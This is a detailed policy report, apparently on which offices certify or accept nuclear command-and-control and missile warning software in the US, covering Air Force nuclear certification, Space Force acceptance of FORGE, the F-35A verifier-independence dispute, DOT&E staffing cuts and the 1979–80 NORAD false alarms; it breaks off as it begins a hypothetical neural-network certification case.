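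The White House reviews the NRC's rules but leaves individual licenses to the commission. The president's power to remove commissioners threatens individual decisions more directly. Congress wrote the 1974 act to let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson, a former chair, who said he was given no cause. A president who can dismiss commissioners without cause can pressure them on any decision. The problem would be worse for a body that certified warning software, because the president also commands the forces that use the software.

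Limerick provides some evidence of how the staff behaved after the orders. Constellation sent seven of its 30 letters after the May order, including the main ones defending the interface module, so the staff were still pressing for answers. But they approved the system without the physical test they had proposed. The published evaluation doesn't connect dropping the test to the orders, and engineers could have dropped it for purely technical reasons.

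If the 18-month limit for new reactors had applied to Limerick, the decision would have been due in March 2024, before Constellation ran its additional simulations. The NRC would have had to refuse the application or approve it with less evidence, unless it could attribute the delay to Constellation, which the order accepts as grounds for pausing the deadline. A regulator facing a deadline can still refuse an incomplete application, and refusal is then the only safe answer, but its staff need enough political protection to give it.

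### AI in reactor safety systems

The NRC does not appear to have published specific requirements for AI that performs a reactor's safety functions. Its most recent AI strategy, *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* by its chief AI officer, Flanders, is about the agency's own office work. The NRC wants to use AI to help review license renewals and some reactor applications, prepare inspections and draft documents.

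Companies are also starting to use language models to write the documents they submit. Guerra and Khlaaf object that licensing documents are meant to make engineers reason about why a plant is safe, and that a small error can have serious consequences. If one model drafts the application and another helps review it, both may also miss the same errors, much as four channels running the same software can share a fault.

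The closest thing to a common position on AI inside nuclear plants is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a September 2024 paper by the American, British and Canadian regulators. It offers principles rather than requirements. The regulators recommend judging each use of AI by how much autonomy the system has and how bad a failure would be, and they expect established safety engineering to apply alongside any new methods.

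The Limerick review suggests that a neural network would be difficult to approve under the existing rules. The staff expected predictable behavior, requirements they could trace into the code, and thorough testing. They refused to treat a chip with fixed logic as simple, so they would hardly treat a neural network that way. A company could avoid having to prove that the network is reliable by assuming that it fails completely and showing that a different system would keep the plant safe. This works only if the other system can do the job alone and in time.

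### No authority over weapons or warning systems

The NRC could not apply any of this to nuclear command and control. According to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*, the Atomic Energy Act covers both civilian and military uses of nuclear materials, but its licensing requirement is for civilian uses. The NRC does not license nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. Missile warning software is even further outside its authority because it contains no nuclear material and runs no reactor.

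When Congress created the NRC in 1974, it knew that the weapons program would be outside the NRC's licensing authority. The Senate Committee on Government Operations noted that the NRC would have no licensing jurisdiction over the development agency's noncommercial nuclear work. Instead, the committee relied on an assistant administrator within that agency to inspect its facilities, including those used for weapons, and report to the agency's head. Congress later added the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise on safety at the Department of Energy's weapons sites, but it did not create a licensing authority like the NRC for the weapons program.

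## Who approves nuclear command and missile warning software today

The military has two separate chains of approval instead of a licensing authority. Software that helps to aim, arm or release a nuclear weapon goes through a certification program that requires several signatures. Missile warning software goes through operational acceptance, which requires the signature of the command that will operate it. Most of the rules for both chains are public, but little of the evidence behind individual decisions is.

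### Software in Air Force nuclear weapon systems

Each military department certifies its own nuclear weapon systems. The Air Force's program covers bombers, fighters and land-based missiles. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), an instruction last changed in March 2026, assigns the roles. Units may use only certified equipment and software in nuclear operations.

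The process starts in the program office, which buys the system. Its manager and the command that will use the system decide whether a new or modified item might need nuclear certification. If so, the manager sends an impact statement to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, which circulates it to the other offices involved. They either tell the program office that no certification is necessary or list the tasks it must complete. If certification is necessary, the program office writes a detailed plan, and work begins once the center approves it.

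For software, the program office also appoints a development organization and, where necessary, a verification organization to check the developer's work. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (manual 91-119, 2020), the Air Force Safety Center decides whether a program needs an independent verifier and must agree that the proposed verifier is independent. The verifier submits a plan to the Safety Center for approval, checks the software, and reports directly to the center.

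The Safety Center's weapons safety division then decides whether to issue a nuclear safety design certification letter. This is full certification because a named office applies published requirements and can withhold the letter. The Air Force calls the Safety Center its "independent agency" for this purpose. The center does not buy or fly the aircraft, but it is part of the Air Force, as are the people who do.

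The Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group studies the whole weapon system and drafts the safety rules under which crews may operate it. ("Surety" is the military's term for the combined safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons.) The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment must approve those rules before anyone uses the system with real weapons. The Under Secretary is the most senior official in the approval chain and is outside the Air Force, but approves operating rules rather than software. The same official also oversees the department's weapons purchases.

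The Nuclear Weapons Center also certifies that the aircraft or missile is compatible with the weapon, and its commander signs a summary letter when all the design tasks are complete. The command that will use the system then trains and inspects its first unit and sends its own letter. The center issues the final nuclear certification only after these steps.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) traced approvals through this chain for three aircraft due to carry a new bomb, the B61-12. The center's commander approved the design certification of the F-15E on 22 April 2022, the B-2 on 8 July and the F-35A on 29 September. The F-15E and B-2 letters identify a specific version of the aircraft's software, so a later version would need its own review. The inspector general found that the Air Force had complied with its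 certification requirements for all three aircraft, although the F-35 program had trouble interpreting the requirements for independent verification.

The Department of Energy, which produces the warheads and bombs, also certifies software for the equipment it supplies, and the National Security Agency certifies software for its keys, codes and algorithms. The Air Force accepts their certifications as long as the software runs under the conditions for which they qualified it. If the Air Force moves Energy Department software onto hardware that the Air Force maintains, the program office must start an Air Force certification. Both agencies are outside the Air Force, but they certify software that they produced and maintain themselves.

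### Why the weapon rules stop short of missile warning

The scope clause of Department of the Air Force Manual 91-119 covers any software that handles data used to target, prearm or arm a nuclear weapon, to launch or release it, to authorize or monitor its use, or to make it safe. It also covers programmable chips that do the same jobs, some facility controls, certain test software, and any software that interfaces with any of these, but it does not name missile warning.

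The rest of the manual makes it hard to defend applying the clause to warning satellites, though someone could argue that they literally monitor the use of nuclear weapons by an enemy. The clause refers to a chapter on "critical signals", which begin with an authorized person's decision to act and end with something happening to the weapon. Warning comes before that decision. The manual even exempts the software that plans an aircraft's mission, because a person enters the targeting data into the weapon system afterwards, and warning software is further from the weapon than mission-planning software.

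The reference to software that interfaces with weapon software gives a better argument for including warning systems. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) lists a link that carries data from the squadron that runs the warning satellites into "the strategic missile warning and nuclear command and control networks". If one of those networks automatically feeds software that handles targeting or launch orders, the clause could apply. But for software that merely interfaces with weapon software, the manual refers to regression testing, the lightest of its three types of check, which the developer's own organization may carry out. Such a test would show that the warning software had not disturbed the weapon's controls, but not whether the warnings were accurate.

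The exclusion follows from what the Air Force means by nuclear safety. The Department of the Air Force bases its criteria on four Department of Defense standards, which require measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, to prevent deliberate launch or release without orders from a competent authority, to prevent inadvertent launch or release, and to keep weapons secure. These standards do not guard against a valid order based on false information. If the president ordered a launch because of a false alarm, the launch would be deliberate and properly authorized, and every safety device on the missile could work perfectly without preventing it.

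Some communications equipment that carries launch orders is outside the strictest rules for a similar reason. Under the manual, a component has no safety impact on an encrypted command if it only passes the command along and cannot interpret or meaningfully alter it.

The Air Force may still have certified a warning system, either because of an interface or as a precaution. The manual applies to the Space Force until that service publishes its own guidance, so the Space Force can seek certification under it. There appears to be no public record of any warning satellite, radar or ground system being certified that way.

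The Master Nuclear Certification List is the sole authority on what the Air Force has certified, so it would show whether that includes any missile warning system. The Department of the Air Force restricts access to people on a government network with a government identity card. Even NATO allies that equip their own aircraft for American bombs receive only an extract. The scope clause makes it unlikely that a warning system is on the list, but nobody outside the government can check.

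### How Strategic Command certified infrared sensors

US Strategic Command, a military command outside the Air Force, has certified parts of the warning system. It certified the first SBIRS infrared payload in a highly elliptical orbit in December 2008 and the second on 7 August 2009. Wade reported in *USSTRATCOM accepts America’s newest missile warning payload* that the second certification allowed operators in his own unit, the 11th Space Warning Squadron, to send launch reports from the new sensor into the national warning network and a parallel network for regional commanders.

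The first certification covered the ground system as well as the payload. Lockheed Martin, which led the team that built them, said the certification demonstrated that they could provide "timely, accurate and unambiguous warning data". Neither Wade nor the company gave a false alarm rate or a missed-detection probability, or said who had tested the system. A named authority made a formal decision, but outsiders cannot tell what requirements the sensors had to meet.

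Strategic Command was partly independent of the SBIRS program, since the Air Force bought the system and Air Force Space Command operated it. But Strategic Command was approving a system that its own commanders were waiting to use. It depended on the warnings for its nuclear mission, and at that time it was also the combatant command responsible for space operations.

Strategic Command was due to have the same role for the first SBIRS satellite in geosynchronous orbit a few years later. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that operators would feed the satellite's live data into operational networks during a trial period, which would end when Strategic Command declared the satellite and its ground processing operationally proven.

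### How the Space Force accepts warning systems now

In 2019, responsibility for military space operations moved from Strategic Command to a new US Space Command, and that December the Space Force became a separate service. Its Space Operations Command, which has since become Combat Forces Command, took charge of the warning squadrons.

The head of Space Operations Command, or a delegate, decides whether to accept new and modified systems for operational use, under the command's manual *Combat Force Proponent* (2025). The Space Force can then offer an accepted system to a combatant command as ready for use. The manual gives the Upgraded Early Warning Radar as an example, so the procedure applies to radars as well as satellites.

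A May 2025 supplement to the Space Force's instruction on system acceptance contains the detailed rules. Combat Forces Command's *HQ CFC Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 13-604_SPOCSUP, System Acceptance, 2 May 2025* (2026) amends that supplement. The buying organization first authorizes the system for fielding, and the operating command agrees to take it. The system then goes through a trial period with the unit that will run it. A review panel, normally chaired by the officer who will make the final decision, considers the results. That officer can accept the system, accept it with conditions, or reject it.

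Space Training and Readiness Command tests systems independently and makes recommendations to the operating command, but it cannot block acceptance. The head of the operating command can also decide that a system needs no formal test. In that case, the unit receiving the system must supply its own estimate, partly to confirm that it is ready to take over.

Who approves the software depends mainly on the size of the program. The command's deputy commander or the senior officer responsible for operations decides for the largest programs, and officers on the headquarters staff decide for smaller ones. For a permanent modification to an existing system, the commander of the Mission Delta, the unit whose squadrons use the system, can give approval. The unit for missile warning is Mission Delta 4. Headquarters may keep the decision if it considers a delivery high-risk.

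These rules matter for AI because much of it will probably be added to existing software. Northrop Grumman's track filter for SBIRS, for example, looks like a permanent modification. The officer responsible for the crews using the filter could approve it unless headquarters took over the decision.

Retraining the filter later is harder to classify. Routine maintenance that preserves a system's established performance, such as a software patch, needs no acceptance decision. A program office could call retraining maintenance because it aims to preserve accuracy, or a modification because the filter might treat some tracks differently afterwards. That choice could determine whether anyone has to formally accept the new version.

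The conditions attached to an acceptance are called liens. Each lien records a requirement the system has not met, the consequences of operating without meeting it, and a plan and deadline for correcting the problem. The guidance memorandum, issued in July 2026, also requires a formal request for any significant extension. Only the authority that accepted the system may close a lien, unless it has formally delegated that power.

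A lien can cover a serious fault. Combat Forces Command attached a sample lien for officers to follow, about a system that stops responding when it has to display more than 500 friendly units. It describes the system as unsuitable for deployment in a major theater of war until engineers fix it. Liens make such problems visible inside the command and make someone responsible for them. But a public announcement that the Space Force has "accepted" a system does not mean the system met every requirement.

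The criteria for acceptance also cover much more than safety. Space Operations Command lists 30 areas that its staff must consider, including funding, training, cyber defense and public affairs. Safety is one of them, and the manual defines it in terms of acceptable risk, preventing mishaps, and protecting personnel and critical assets. This general definition does not require a limit on false alarms, though a program's own acceptance plan could set one.

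### The acceptance of FORGE

The Space Force used this procedure in September 2025 for the second delivery of FORGE, which included SciTec's processing software. Space Systems Command, whose System Delta 84 managed the program, said the software went to an intelligence squadron as well as the 11th Space Warning Squadron. The program manager for the processing software was a former space operator, and both sides praised their close collaboration. Such collaboration is good engineering practice, since crews can point out problems that developers would miss. It also means that the system's future users helped shape it before their command accepted it.

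Neither Space Systems Command nor SciTec mentioned certification by Strategic Command, US Space Command or any other body outside the Space Force. They did not identify the officer who signed, the acceptance criteria or any liens. FORGE is a large program, so the signature probably came from headquarters rather than the Mission Delta. If Space Operations Command treated the delivery as a modification of an existing system, the Mission Delta's commander could have signed.

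In DefenseScoop's *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment*, the officer in charge of the program said he expected upgrades at least once a year. In October 2025, SciTec announced plans for four more major operational milestones over the next 24 months and said it could now improve the working system continuously. A certifier would therefore have to handle a series of versions, some of which might count as maintenance under the Space Force's rules.

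Other warning systems have also entered service through operational acceptance. *SSC's SBIRS Baseline Release control authority transferred to Space Operations Command* (SatNews, 2024) reported that Space Operations Command accepted a new SBIRS release after a trial period. On 25 April 2025, the Space Force accepted a ground system designed to keep missile warning working in severely degraded conditions, according to Military Embedded Systems. Space Systems Command describes that system as vital to nuclear command and control. The system also detects nuclear explosions, which helps commanders identify an attacker and plan further strikes.

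### A possible second approval

Another command may still have to approve a warning system before its data enter the national network. In an instruction on satellite operations, Air Force Space Command, the Space Force's predecessor, cited a Strategic Command procedure for accepting satellites. It also cited rules from Strategic Command and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, on controlling changes to the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system. The commands that received the warnings thus had some formal control over changes to the system that produced them.

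It is unclear whether those rules remain in force, or whether US Space Command has inherited some of them. NORAD and US Space Command still have a strong interest in such control because the squadrons send their warnings to both. However, the Space Force's 2025 supplement makes combatant command representatives optional members of the trial review panel, and the FORGE announcements did not mention a second approval. The certifying role that Strategic Command held in 2009 appears, at least publicly, to have passed to the Space Force command that operates the system. Any second approval would still come from a military user of the warnings.

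### Who governs NC3 as a whole

Responsibility for NC3 is more centralized than approval of its software. Strategic Command is the operational commander for the whole enterprise, but the systems belong to many parts of the Department of Defense. Under a 2013 law, a council of senior defense officials also oversees the communications that national leaders would use. The Congressional Research Service describes further requirements from Congress, including annual assessments of NC3's budget and resilience to cyberattack. These arrangements help officials set priorities and find weaknesses across the enterprise, but they don't require anyone outside the department to approve a software release.

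Congress also addressed AI directly in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which states as policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, such as the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the need for a positive human act to carry out a decision. All three examples concern what happens once leaders are ready to give an order or have given one. Like the Air Force's scope clause, the policy statement does not mention missile warning. It also does not appoint anyone to check compliance.

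Central responsibility for the system does not guarantee that anyone fully understands it. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months. But he said he could not effectively explain why the system was so reliable, because others had built it in pieces 50 years earlier.

### What Instruction 526-01 covers

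Strategic Command's Instruction 526-01 of June 2020, now partly declassified, shows how it supervises the measurement of command procedures. The Nautilus Institute, a research organization, obtained the instruction through a freedom of information request. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, gives two titles for it. The title in the abstract refers to missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions, but the correct title, in the first endnote, is *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting*. The instruction sets rules for testing weapon systems, so it is not evidence that Strategic Command certifies missile warning software.

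Its closest connection to command software is a measure called command and control procedures reliability, the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything necessary to commit a weapon when directed. The measure covers the period from the order's transmission to the weapon's release. This includes decoding and authenticating the message and unlocking the weapon, but not the warning that may have led to the order.

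Each military service chooses how to calculate this probability, for example with a moving average of recent tests or a cumulative record. The service submits its method to an office in Strategic Command for approval, measures its own systems, and reports the results every year. Strategic Command's approval applies only to the method and is not a finding that any particular software is safe to use.

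The government released the method, but Strategic Command removed many of the statistical thresholds from the published version, and the reliability figures for deployed systems remain classified. A few standards are public. For the airborne system that can launch land-based missiles, connectivity of 99 percent counts as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 percent as unacceptable.

Hayes objects that the services' methods may not be comparable, and that Strategic Command leaves the result out of its estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target. In his hypothetical example, a missile is 90 percent reliable but its crew has only an 85 percent chance of receiving and carrying out the order, so the chance that both succeed is 76.5 percent. He fears that leaders who see only the 90 percent figure will be overconfident.

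Hayes also cites a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, that nobody can meaningfully reduce communications during a nuclear war to a single probability. This partly undercuts the first objection, because if the figure is that uncertain, Strategic Command has a reason to use it only to find problems and trends, the instruction's stated purpose. Hayes's concern about AI is more persuasive because the instruction has no measures for the ways AI software can fail, though Strategic Command may have revised it since 2020.

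### The signatures compared

The table lists the publicly known approvals. Operating rules have a separate row because the Under Secretary approves the rules but not the weapon software.

| Type of software | Who checks | Who signs | To whom the signer reports | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force software that targets, arms, launches or releases nuclear weapons | A verification organization that the program office appoints, subject to the Safety Center's agreement | The Safety Center for nuclear safety design; the Nuclear Weapons Center's commander for the overall certification | The Air Force's chief of safety; Air Force Materiel Command | The rules and some certification dates, but not the master list |
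| Operating rules for those weapon systems | The Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group | The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment | The secretary of defense | The approval procedure |
| Software in Energy Department equipment | The Department of Energy | The Department of Energy | The secretary of energy | The division of responsibility, but not individual results |
| Keys, codes and algorithms in National Security Agency equipment | The National Security Agency | The National Security Agency | The secretary of defense | The division of responsibility, but not individual results |
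| SBIRS payloads in elliptical orbits and their ground processing, 2008–2009 | Not public | Strategic Command | The secretary of defense | The decisions and their dates, but not the performance figures |
| Missile warning software today, including FORGE | Space Training and Readiness Command and the unit that will operate it | An officer of Combat Forces Command, formerly Space Operations Command | The head of that command, and through them the chief of space operations | The procedure and some acceptance dates, but not the test results or liens |

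## How to tell whether a Pentagon review is independent

The Department of Defense often calls its reviews of its own systems independent. The word can mean independent of the contractor, the program office, the military service or the secretary of defense. The following six questions, asked in order, show which meaning applies.

1. Who picks the reviewer? An office that chooses its own examiner can choose a lenient one, or one it has grown comfortable with.
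2. Who pays? A reviewer that needs the program's money next year has a reason to keep the program happy. A senior official who cannot overrule a reviewer may still be able to cut its staff.
3. Where do the two chains of command meet? At some level the reviewer and the program usually answer to the same person. The lower that level is, the more likely it is that the same person also has to deliver the system on time.
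4. Who sees the findings first? If the program office does, it can press for changes before anyone else reads them.
5. Can the reviewer stop the system from entering service? If not, it is only giving advice.
6. Does anyone outside the department learn the result? For a classified system this may have to be a congressional committee rather than the public.

The early answers affect the later ones. The power to refuse makes little difference if the program picked a reviewer who will never use it. A certifier can be independent without making its work public, but outsiders then have to take all the other answers on trust.

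### The Air Force's rules for verifiers

The Air Force has unusually detailed public rules on the independence of software reviewers, but they cover nuclear weapon systems and probably not missile warning. The Department of the Air Force requires a verifier that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer for its two most demanding kinds of check. One determines whether the software meets its nuclear safety requirements, and the other also looks for sabotage and unauthorized behavior.

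The verifier and the developer cannot belong to the same company or government organization. If both are government bodies, they cannot share a manager below the commander of a major command (one of the Air Force's largest divisions) or the director of an agency. For three years, or the length of the last software release cycle if that was longer, the developer cannot hire a former member of the verification team to work on the same program, but can hire them for other work.

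Other rules protect the technical work. The verifier assembles its own tools, mostly from the original suppliers, and may not tell the developer how it plans to test the software. Its staff sign nondisclosure agreements. The two organizations may share a laboratory, but not at the same time. At the end, the verifier should rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the copy the developer delivered. A match confirms that the Air Force is about to install the same software the verifier checked.

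These rules are strong on the chain of command and on who sees the findings, because the verifier reports directly to the Air Force Safety Center. They are weaker on the choice of verifier. The program office chooses the verifier with the Safety Center's agreement, but the office is under more pressure than anyone to finish the software. The verifier must be independent of the developer but not of the program office, which probably also pays for the work. Only the Safety Center, not the verifier, can stop the software. The public does not normally see the verifier's report.

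### The F-35A dispute

The independence rules were hard to apply to the F-35A fighter because its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, owned the laboratory that the verifiers needed. The team that verified the aircraft's software for carrying the B61-12 bomb finished its report in June 2021. That October, the chief of the Safety Center's weapons safety division sent a memorandum with a subject line beginning "Violation of Independence" to the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the chief questioned how the program had formed the team and how far the contractor had been involved. The inspector general's office blacked out most of the other details in its published report.

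According to the verifiers' own report, Lockheed Martin's engineers set up and operated the laboratory during the tests. The company was reluctant to give the team full access to its source code and laboratories, and instead provided the code for the aircraft's nuclear role and made its software specialists available. The team wrote that it had "continually strived for independence" but had to rely on the company at times. F-35 officials told the inspector general that the Air Force had no F-35A test laboratory of its own because the contractor owned the equipment and software.

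In December 2021 the F-35 program office and the Safety Center agreed on how to proceed. The published report does not describe the steps, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team repeated any tests or only documented them better. The Safety Center accepted the verification and issued its letter on 20 July 2022, nine months after the complaint.

The inspector general found the certification compliant overall and concluded that the team had remained independent. To assess the team's independence, investigators read the verification report, interviewed the team and the program office, and confirmed that the team had signed a statement attesting to its own independence.

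Colonel Andrew Lazar, by then head of the weapons safety division, read a draft and objected in March 2024. He wrote that the team had not been independent throughout and that the verification had complied with the rules only after the Safety Center intervened. The inspector general replied that the center had supplied no documents showing a violation and that the evaluation did not cover the specifics of the aircraft's verification.

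Lazar's argument is stronger. An evaluation that omits the specifics of the verification cannot show that the contractor had no influence over it, and the team's signature is little further evidence. But the inspector general had a fair point that it was hard to prove anyone had broken the rules, because the 2020 manual did not define technical, managerial or financial independence and had no rule on whether a verifier could use the contractor's laboratory.

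The case is good evidence that a reviewer inside the Air Force can stand up to an important program. The Safety Center complained in writing to a senior official outside its own service, held back its letter, and repeated the complaint after it had won. But no rule can make a verifier independent if the government has not bought the right to examine and run the software without the contractor's help. The department should buy that right when it writes the contract.

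The inspector general recommended that the Air Force define the three kinds of independence, explain how to select a verifier, and decide when verifiers may use a contractor's laboratory. The Air Force agreed and promised a revised manual by April 2025, but missed that date. Segura reported in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists, some from industry, met for three days to rewrite the manual. Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the meeting to June 2025 and publication to later that year.

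In July 2026, the Air Force's publications site still had the 2020 manual with changes from August 2022. The Air Force made those changes less than three weeks after it accepted the F-35A verification, and one of them clarified the verifier's independence. Some of the detailed rules may therefore be a response to the dispute, but the full revision was at least 15 months late.

### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

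Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after the services had fielded weapons that failed in combat or in tests. The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress and does not buy or operate weapons.

The services run most of the tests, but on major programs operational testing cannot begin until the director approves the plan, and full-rate production cannot begin until the director reports on the results. The law does not require a favorable report. A secretary may still decide to buy a weapon after the director reports that it does not work, and a service may field early versions before testing is complete.

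The office does criticize programs. In fiscal 2025 it rejected one test plan and one master plan because the programs had not set aside enough resources to validate their simulations, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found only four fully effective. In ten of its 28 evaluations, early testing had not produced enough data for a complete assessment.

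On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end its contractor support within a week. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowing the delivery of weapons, and projects that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth also put the office's senior civilians on leave and named Carroll Quade, who had been the Navy department's deputy for testing, as acting director.

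The department's argument has some merit, because Congress did not fix the size of the testing office in law and testing can delay equipment that troops need. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes, but found that they had also reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had more programs than before, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to a contractor's database of test results for about two months. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, members of Congress wrote that, as of May, the department had not provided any analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

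Missile warning would presumably fall to the staff who cover space and strategic warfare. By GAO's count, that group fell from 14 civilian positions to three in June 2025 and was back up to nine by January 2026. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee such programs. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173 in a year, although the office attributes part of the drop to merging entries.

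Programs on a fast-track purchasing route are even less likely to get this scrutiny. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. Some of its staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing.

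DOT&E's March 2026 annual report to Congress has one short chapter on a missile warning program, the SBIRS Survivable Endurable Evolution. This appears to be the ground system for severely degraded conditions that the Space Force accepted in April 2025. The chapter on missile defense also lists the SBIRS satellites and software that turns infrared observations into missile reports for the missile defense network. That software does a similar job to warning software but for different users. No chapter title in the public report mentions FORGE or NC3, though DOT&E may have reviewed NC3 programs in classified reports.

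The report has become harder to find. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". In mid-August POGO could still open files whose addresses it knew, but opening the current oversight list required a government identity card. The law requires the director to give Congress an annual report that is unclassified and free of dissemination controls, so security is a weak reason for hiding documents that the office wrote for release.

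Although this office comes closer to independence on paper than any other tester in the department, the secretary was able to pick its acting head and remove most of its staff with a two-page memorandum. Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. But the director and the officials who buy weapons still answer to the same secretary, and even a fully staffed office could not block a warning system from entering service.

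### The inspector general and the GAO

The Department of Defense inspector general is also appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and can choose what to investigate without a request from the program. The secretary of defense may block an investigation to protect sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then explain the decision to Congress. The president can dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he removed more than a dozen inspectors general across the government.

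The DoD Office of Inspector General announced an audit of NC3 cybersecurity on 12 January 2026. Its *Project Announcement* (2026) gives the aim as assessing how well the department reduces cybersecurity risks in "high-risk" NC3 systems. The auditors may examine warning systems, but the announcement does not name any. A cybersecurity audit is also narrower than certification, because software that is very hard to break into can still report sunlight on clouds as a missile. The office does not appear to have published any results yet.

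An inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them. The department had 1,524 open recommendations from 322 reports, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations as of December 31, 2024*. Much of the work on nuclear systems is also secret. The F-35A report mentions an earlier report, from January 2021, on the nuclear certification of the system that aircraft use to monitor and control their bombs, but the published version blacks out the entire summary.

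GAO is more independent because it belongs to Congress. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. The department does not pay for GAO's work or choose its auditors. GAO normally sends the department a draft for comment before publishing its findings, but GAO decides what to change.

GAO is independent, but it is not a certifier. It cannot stop a system from entering service, and it usually examines how officials manage a program instead of testing the software itself. The department can also be slow to act on GAO's advice. In their August 2026 letter, the members of Congress said the department had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations in a December 2025 GAO report on weapons testing.

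### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

GAO and the Senate had an unusual opportunity to examine missile warning after computers at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, gave false warnings of attack.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and concluded within minutes that the attack was not real. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. NORAD had been testing software on computers connected to that system because it had no separate test facility.

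The second failure began on 3 June 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles launched from submarines, and the numbers kept changing. The Pentagon's screens did not match. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had again detected nothing. NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping to reproduce the fault, which returned on 6 June.

Engineers traced the fault to a failing chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, in a communications computer. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other commands to confirm that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Nothing in the system compared the outgoing message with what the warning computers had calculated.

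Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee and published *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* in October 1980. They counted 147 occasions in 18 months when officers had conferred about a possible threat, in addition to 3,703 routine conferences about sensor data. Overall, they concluded that the machines had produced false information, but people had assessed it correctly and prevented any irreversible response.

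GAO was more critical in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), blaming poor management of a modernization program that dated from the 1960s. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use a standard military computer that was poorly suited to processing warnings as they arrived. An investigation limited to the two incidents could easily have found the bad chip and the misplaced test but missed this poor management decision from years earlier.

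NORAD fixed the immediate problems. It built a separate test facility for about $16 million to keep simulated attacks off the live system. It also changed the test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, and added checks for transmission errors. Replacing the computers took much longer. In 1982 the House Government Operations Committee called them "dangerously obsolete", and the Air Force was still working on their replacements in the 1990s.

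A certifier could have asked whether test data could reach the live displays and whether anything checked outgoing messages, since both weaknesses were part of the design, though it probably could not have predicted which chip would fail. In a 1978 report, before the first false alarm, GAO questioned whether the new computers would help NORAD do its job. GAO was independent, but it had no power to keep the computers out of service.

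### The case for internal review

The false alarms also partly support the department's preference for reviewing its own systems. Military officers recognized both alarms as false, and NORAD's engineers found the bad chip before the outside reports appeared. People who work with a warning system every day know how it normally behaves, which an outside body might take years to learn. They can also see classified data without waiting for a clearance and raise a problem early, when it is cheap to fix.

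The officers who use the software also have a strong interest in its working correctly, because they may be among the first to die if it misses a launch. A contractor's employees work for a company that can profit from selling a flawed product, so there is a serious reason to give military users a veto. But these officers also need new equipment on time and may reasonably accept a known fault because the old system is worse, so they need someone else to tell them when they have accepted too much risk.

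Lazar described the Safety Center's role differently to the people rewriting the software manual. Segura quotes him as saying that his team was there to help programs get their systems to the troops "without slowing you down". A regulator who said this to an aircraft manufacturer would worry many people, especially after the 737 MAX. Yet Lazar had also told the inspector general in writing that the F-35A's verifiers were not independent. A reviewer can be helpful to programs and still be firm with them, provided the reviewer has clear rules and the power to withhold approval.

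Missile warning has no publicly known office with a comparable role. The Space Force's own testers can only make recommendations, and they answer to the chief of space operations, as do the command that buys the system and the command that operates it.

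## What a certifier of AI missile warning would need to see

Suppose a body had the power to refuse missile warning software, and a program office sent it a neural network for approval. The network is invented but realistic. It gives each track from the infrared satellites a score between 0 and 1. Tracks that score above a cut-off appear on the crew's screens as probable missiles. The rest go onto a secondary list, which crews can open but rarely do. The developer has trained the network and frozen its weights.

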